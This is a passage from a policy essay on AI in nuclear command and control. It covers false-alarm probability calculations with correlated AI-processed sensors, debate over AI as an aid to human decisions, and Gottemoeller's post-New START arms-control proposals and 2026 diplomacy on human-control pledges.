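Suppose that each time a system assesses its data, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99% of real attacks. When there is no attack, it gives a false alarm once in 100,000 assessments. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

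(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 1%

Over 10 million assessments, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms. The system is almost never wrong, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

A second sensor of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 99% of real attacks but repeat only one false alarm in 100,000. If both sensors report an attack, the probability that it is real rises to about 99.9%. This is why US practice calls for independent kinds of sensor.

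But suppose one AI model processes the data from both sensors, and the second sensor therefore repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Of the 100 false alarms, 50 would survive the check, along with the one real attack. The probability that a double alarm meant a real attack would then be only about 2%, but an official who believed the sensors were independent would be almost certain that the attack was real. Even if the second sensor repeated just one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, a double alarm would be about as likely to be false as real.

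Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would in effect vote on whether an attack is under way. The calculation supports the idea only if the models make different mistakes, which could be hard to arrange. Since no large nuclear attack has ever happened, developers would have to train the models on synthetic data (artificial records of simulated attacks), and models trained on the same simulations might make the same mistakes. One interviewee urged great care in creating and validating such data.

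The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a severe crisis raised that chance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would be real about 91% of the time. Somebody has to judge how dangerous the situation is, because the sensors cannot. A leader who overestimated the danger would trust a false alarm far too much.

### AI as an aid to human control

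Some specialists think AI can strengthen human control. Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence consultant, defended that view against Scharre in the CSIS debate. She would allow AI almost anywhere in NC3, but would not give it authority to release weapons. She wants computers to classify the threat and calculate flight paths as fast as possible, so that the president can spend more of the missiles' flight time thinking about the consequences. She would also use AI in wargames and exercises to prepare the people who might have to decide. She thinks refusing AI altogether is no longer realistic, because it is already used in missile warning and signal processing.

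Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, added that human judgement also has a poor record. Scharre had cited a 2007 incident in which the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. Andrews suggested that an automatic reminder would have been useful. Scharre agreed that simple checks could help, but he objects to systems so complex that their operators cannot tell when the systems are failing.

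Lin offers more modest examples. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, looking for signs such as money trouble, drug use or security violations. AI could go through the large amount of information involved and flag cases for a human to review. It could also help confirm the identity of someone entering a secure area, for instance from the way they walk. Both uses would help keep the wrong people away from nuclear weapons, but they would not help a president judge a warning.

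Scharre replies to Mineiro that faster analysis will give a president the extra minutes she hopes for only if the president trusts it. Otherwise, he argues, an algorithm's prediction adds more uncertainty to an already confusing situation. He also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars, which he thinks may already be safer than human drivers, because engineers improved them by testing them on real roads and learning from accidents, which isn't possible in nuclear command. He says it would be an "absolute gamechanger" if researchers could reliably explain why a model reached its answer.

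Mineiro's case is strongest for narrow tasks that people can check, such as calculating a trajectory. But when asked how to counter automation bias under time pressure, she said she had no easy answer and that the problem needed more study. Heather Williams, who chaired the debate, asked whether it would always be possible to trace who was responsible for information that AI had helped to produce, and Mineiro said it would not.

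### From principle to rules

Scharre called Xi's statement "a huge diplomatic win". Almost a year before Gottemoeller made the same recommendation in her testimony, he said governments should work out what the promise means in practice and write it into internal guidance on where their forces may and may not use AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for security agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

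Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect a country building silos or submarines, but not its work on AI, which happens indoors. Inspectors would have to see the code running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. Lin puts more hope in each state restraining itself.

That is less of an obstacle here than it would be for a limit on warheads. A government that lets software mislead its own leader is in danger whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to follow good rules even without inspections. One such rule, based on the false-alarm calculation, is that at least one source of warning should reach officials without passing through the same model as the others. Each state could adopt this rule on its own and then describe it to other states. Gottemoeller accepted in 2022 that norms in this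 area would have to work without treaty-style verification.

By July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice. Pressure has come instead from countries without nuclear weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about the risks of AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

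## 2025–2026: What she asks states to agree

In a spoken answer to a senator, Gottemoeller called for governments to spell out the human-control pledge. Her written agenda as New START ended covered warheads, missiles and nuclear tests, and her prepared testimony of February 2026, like December's, does not mention AI. The agenda still matters for AI because it would create meetings and communication links that talks about AI also need.

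### Proposals as New START ran out

In *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* (Foreign Affairs, April 2025), Gottemoeller called for parallel nuclear negotiations with China and Russia. She thought President Trump's frequent remarks about nuclear weapons, which he had called "big monsters", offered an opening at a time when arms control was dying.

In her December testimony, Gottemoeller explained why the talks should be separate. Russia has active production lines and could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles, so with Russia she wanted to keep the existing limits in place. She therefore supported President Putin's September 2025 offer to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired. She also wanted both countries to resume the inspections and data exchanges that Putin had suspended in 2023, so that each would start the year with current information about the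 other's forces.

China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces. Gottemoeller wanted Trump to begin a conversation with Xi about the value of predictability and to come away with a few tangible steps.

| Proposal | With whom | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep New START's limits for one more year | Russia | None |
| Ban fractional orbital bombardment | China | Indirect: it would protect warning time |
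| Set up a nuclear risk reduction centre | China | Indirect: it could help officials check a doubtful warning |
| Ban nuclear-armed drones | Russia first, then others | Possible, since drones can be autonomous |
| Discuss what the nuclear testing moratorium permits | P5 | None |
| Discuss missile defence | P5 | Indirect: she thinks new technologies might help |
| Discuss new technologies and nuclear stability | Potential adversaries | Probably includes AI, which she does not name |
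| Define "a person in the loop" (spoken answer) | China | Direct |

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a nuclear weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. The weapon can approach from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole, and its target is hard to predict while it is in orbit. Satellites might still detect the launch, but ground radars might confirm the attack very late or not at all, leaving the president without the independent second sensor that guards against false alarms. Of all Gottemoeller's proposals, the ban on these systems would do most to protect decision time, though she does not give this reason for it in her testimony.

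The risk reduction centre would copy one that already links Washington and Moscow, and would let American and Chinese officials communicate routinely about managing nuclear risks. The US–Russian link carries notices of missile launches, among other things. If China announced a test in advance, American officers who detected the launch would have information from outside the warning system. Lin thinks no AI inside the system can supply such information. But a centre for routine messages could not replace a direct line between leaders when a warning leaves only minutes to respond.

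The drone proposal comes from an October 2025 Financial Times opinion article, *The US and Russia can lead the way in banning nuclear-armed drones*. Gottemoeller cites it in her February testimony to support a wider ban on nuclear-armed short- and intermediate-range missiles. She calls the wider ban a longer-term prospect and says it should extend well beyond the P5. She defines the banned weapons there by their range and does not mention human control. A drone ban would still remove one version of Vaddi's difficult scenario for the pledge, in which autonomous weapons choose their own targets after a president has approved the mission.

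### Why predictability matters to her

In *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, her testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee two days before New START expired, Gottemoeller (2026) argued that deterrence and arms control strengthen each other, though people too often treat them as opposites. Deterrence is stable when governments can predict what their rivals will deploy, and treaties help them do so through limits, data exchanges, notices of changes and inspections. Without that information, a government may spend more than it needs to on nuclear weapons, at the expense of conventional forces.

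She adds that talking is itself a deterrent. When American officials demand that Russia explain something it has done, they also show that they noticed, and they can tell the Russians how the United States would respond if Russia went further.

New START's last years give this argument mixed support. Gottemoeller says US satellites and other national systems could confirm that Russia stayed within the limits after inspections stopped. But in her December testimony she quotes a State Department finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Weaver (2025) opposed the extension in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, partly because Washington could not verify Russian compliance. He counted at least nine arms control agreements that Russia had violated under Putin, and thought the old limits made little sense when the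 United States would probably face two nuclear peers. Gottemoeller answered that one more year of the limits would not stop the United States from preparing to add warheads.

When New START expired, the United States and Russia also lost their commitment, in force since 1972, not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Gottemoeller had warned of this in December. In 2021 she had hoped to extend the commitment to newer networks of sensors, but the two countries would now have to restore it first.

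### Risks before limits

Gottemoeller describes the Chinese as "fiercely reluctant" to discuss limits. She suspects that they want either to build up to American and Russian levels or to wait until those levels come down. But she finds them more open to discussing nuclear risks. She cites an arms control white paper of November 2025, in which China for the first time showed some willingness to explore "transparency" about nuclear weapons. She also reports that Chinese participants in Track 2 talks have begun to give reasons for China's build-up, though she does not take those reasons at face value. Starting with risks makes sense, because a state can discuss accidents and misunderstandings without giving up any warheads. But none of this evidence is a commitment by the Chinese government.

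She told the senators that if she could meet the P5 "tomorrow", she would have two immediate priorities. One would be to discuss what the moratorium on nuclear testing permits. Governments may understand it differently, and she wanted specialists to compare their views in private. She also proposed a joint experiment modelled on one from 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to clarify how to monitor a treaty. The new version would use subcritical experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and China could take part.

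Her other priority was missile defence. Drones and missiles have spread so widely, even to groups such as the Houthis in Yemen, that every nuclear state will want better defences. But a state whose rival had very strong defences might doubt that its own missiles would get through. She wanted the five governments to discuss how to defend themselves without creating that doubt, and suggested that new technologies or more openness about the defences might help. She opposed a comprehensive shield for the United States because she thought it would waste money and fuel an arms race.

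Gottemoeller comes closest to putting AI on the negotiating agenda near the end of her testimony. She wrote that "we have not yet understood the role that new technologies will play" in disrupting or sustaining nuclear stability. She called these technologies "vital topics" for talks with potential adversaries, but placed them among the century's long-running challenges, not her priorities for tomorrow.

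Choosing the P5 had a practical advantage, since it includes China, Britain and France as well as the United States and Russia. According to The Cipher Brief's *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, Trump wanted China to join negotiations, and Putin replied that Britain and France should then join too.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States did not take up Putin's offer. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, recounts that a news report on the treaty's last day described an American–Russian understanding to act in good faith and spend six months discussing an update. Later that day Trump announced that a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" would replace New START. Negotiations had still not begun on 28 September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" and that he expected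 long, meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Trump raised nuclear weapons with Xi in Beijing in May and said he had received "a very positive response". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Wang spoke instead of a constructive relationship "of strategic stability", and that the White House then adopted similar wording. The association thinks China uses the phrase to refer to politics and economics as much as the military balance. Two governments can therefore use the same words and mean different things, which is a reason for caution in relying on the human-control pledge.

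Progress on AI was faster. When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The crisis communications could serve some of the same purposes as the nuclear risk reduction centre that Gottemoeller proposed, though neither measure creates one.

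On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which fits Gottemoeller's expectation that China would talk about risks before limits. But Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks and that Wang promised continued coordination at working level.

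Trump and Xi also discussed AI separately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise he described is wider than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but it is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

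### Making the pledge specific

Gottemoeller has not published a plan for turning the human-control pledge into rules. On nuclear testing, states say they observe a moratorium but have not agreed on exactly what it permits, and she proposes that specialists compare their interpretations in private. Governments could do the same with the pledge, though she does not draw this parallel herself.

States would first need shared definitions. Negotiators could take each stage of a nuclear decision in turn, from the first warning to the order to stop firing, and write down what a person must do. Even basic terms may take time to agree on. Before the US–China AI talks planned for September, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge, predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would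 try to agree on what counts as a frontier AI model.

Each state could then explain its own practice, such as a rule that one source of warning must bypass the AI model that processes the others. This would extend Gottemoeller's argument about predictability from the number of weapons to the behaviour of the people and machines that control them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) makes a related proposal for military AI in general. The United States and China would discuss scenarios such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target, so that each could tell an accident from a deliberate act. Agreed norms could come later, through talks between the two militaries.

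Secrecy limits how detailed such explanations can be. A rival that knew which officer checked a warning, and with what data, would know whom to deceive or which link to cut. States could more safely describe the rule than the equipment and people that carry it out. The US State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025) says there is "significant value" in joint statements that give assurance about how states adopt new technologies. A statement offers some assurance if breaking it would embarrass or harm the government, but it does not prove what the government is doing.

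Crisis links are the part of this programme that is most clearly Gottemoeller's. In 2021 she proposed better connections between leaders, and in 2025 she proposed the US–Chinese centre. Such links would be useful even if the definitions stayed vague, because a government whose system has malfunctioned needs a quick way to warn the other side.

Verification is much harder, as both she and Lin have acknowledged. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a warning centre has staff or that a country has a second network of radars. They could watch an exercise in which officers reject a false warning. But none of this would show what the software does on an ordinary day, or whether tired officers accept its output without checking it.

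Inspecting the code would be of limited help. If a state let foreign experts examine its warning software, they could record a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, and later use it to check whether a copy was the same. But to confirm that the real warning system was running that copy, they would need access to its computers, which no nuclear state is likely to give a rival. Any routine update would also change the fingerprint, so the experts would have to inspect the software again.

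A more realistic exercise would borrow from the 1988 experiment. Officers from several countries could run the same invented attack data through a demonstration system and compare the points at which their rules require a person to act. They would learn what each government means by its promise, but not whether the government keeps it at home.

### How much to ask for

Other specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, who helped originate the American pledge, wants US–China talks on AI safety to aim for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about risks as an arms control negotiation. It also considers Triolo's less demanding idea, a mechanism for managing crises with agreed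 red lines on matters such as "autonomous military escalation", too ambitious for the next phase.

Gottemoeller's position on human control is closer to Triolo's than to McGuire's. She wants states to define a rule of conduct, and has not asked them to limit the capabilities of AI models in nuclear command. This avoids some of the verification problem, since states don't have to measure how powerful a rival's software is. But if Brookings is right about the next phase, states may not agree even on a definition soon.

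Some critics oppose any talks with Beijing because they think diplomacy encourages accommodation. Much like Gottemoeller, CNAS responds that talks also let a government deliver firm messages and can strengthen deterrence.

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls on the P5 to go beyond discussing risks. He wants them to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to their existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Gottemoeller also wants a new treaty, but she does not share his position on a freeze. She told senators that the United States should plan to deploy extra warheads in case China reaches 1,500 by 2035, although she saw no need to start loading them now.

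China would also have reason to refuse a freeze. Croucher puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and Gottemoeller cites an estimate of about 3,700 for the American stockpile. A freeze would leave China, which is still expanding its arsenal, with roughly a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

Kimball has a good objection to relying on dialogue, however. The P5 have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, and he says they have produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament. Gottemoeller's answer is to give the participants practical projects, such as the joint testing experiment, that might build enough trust for harder negotiations, though she has not yet proposed one for AI.
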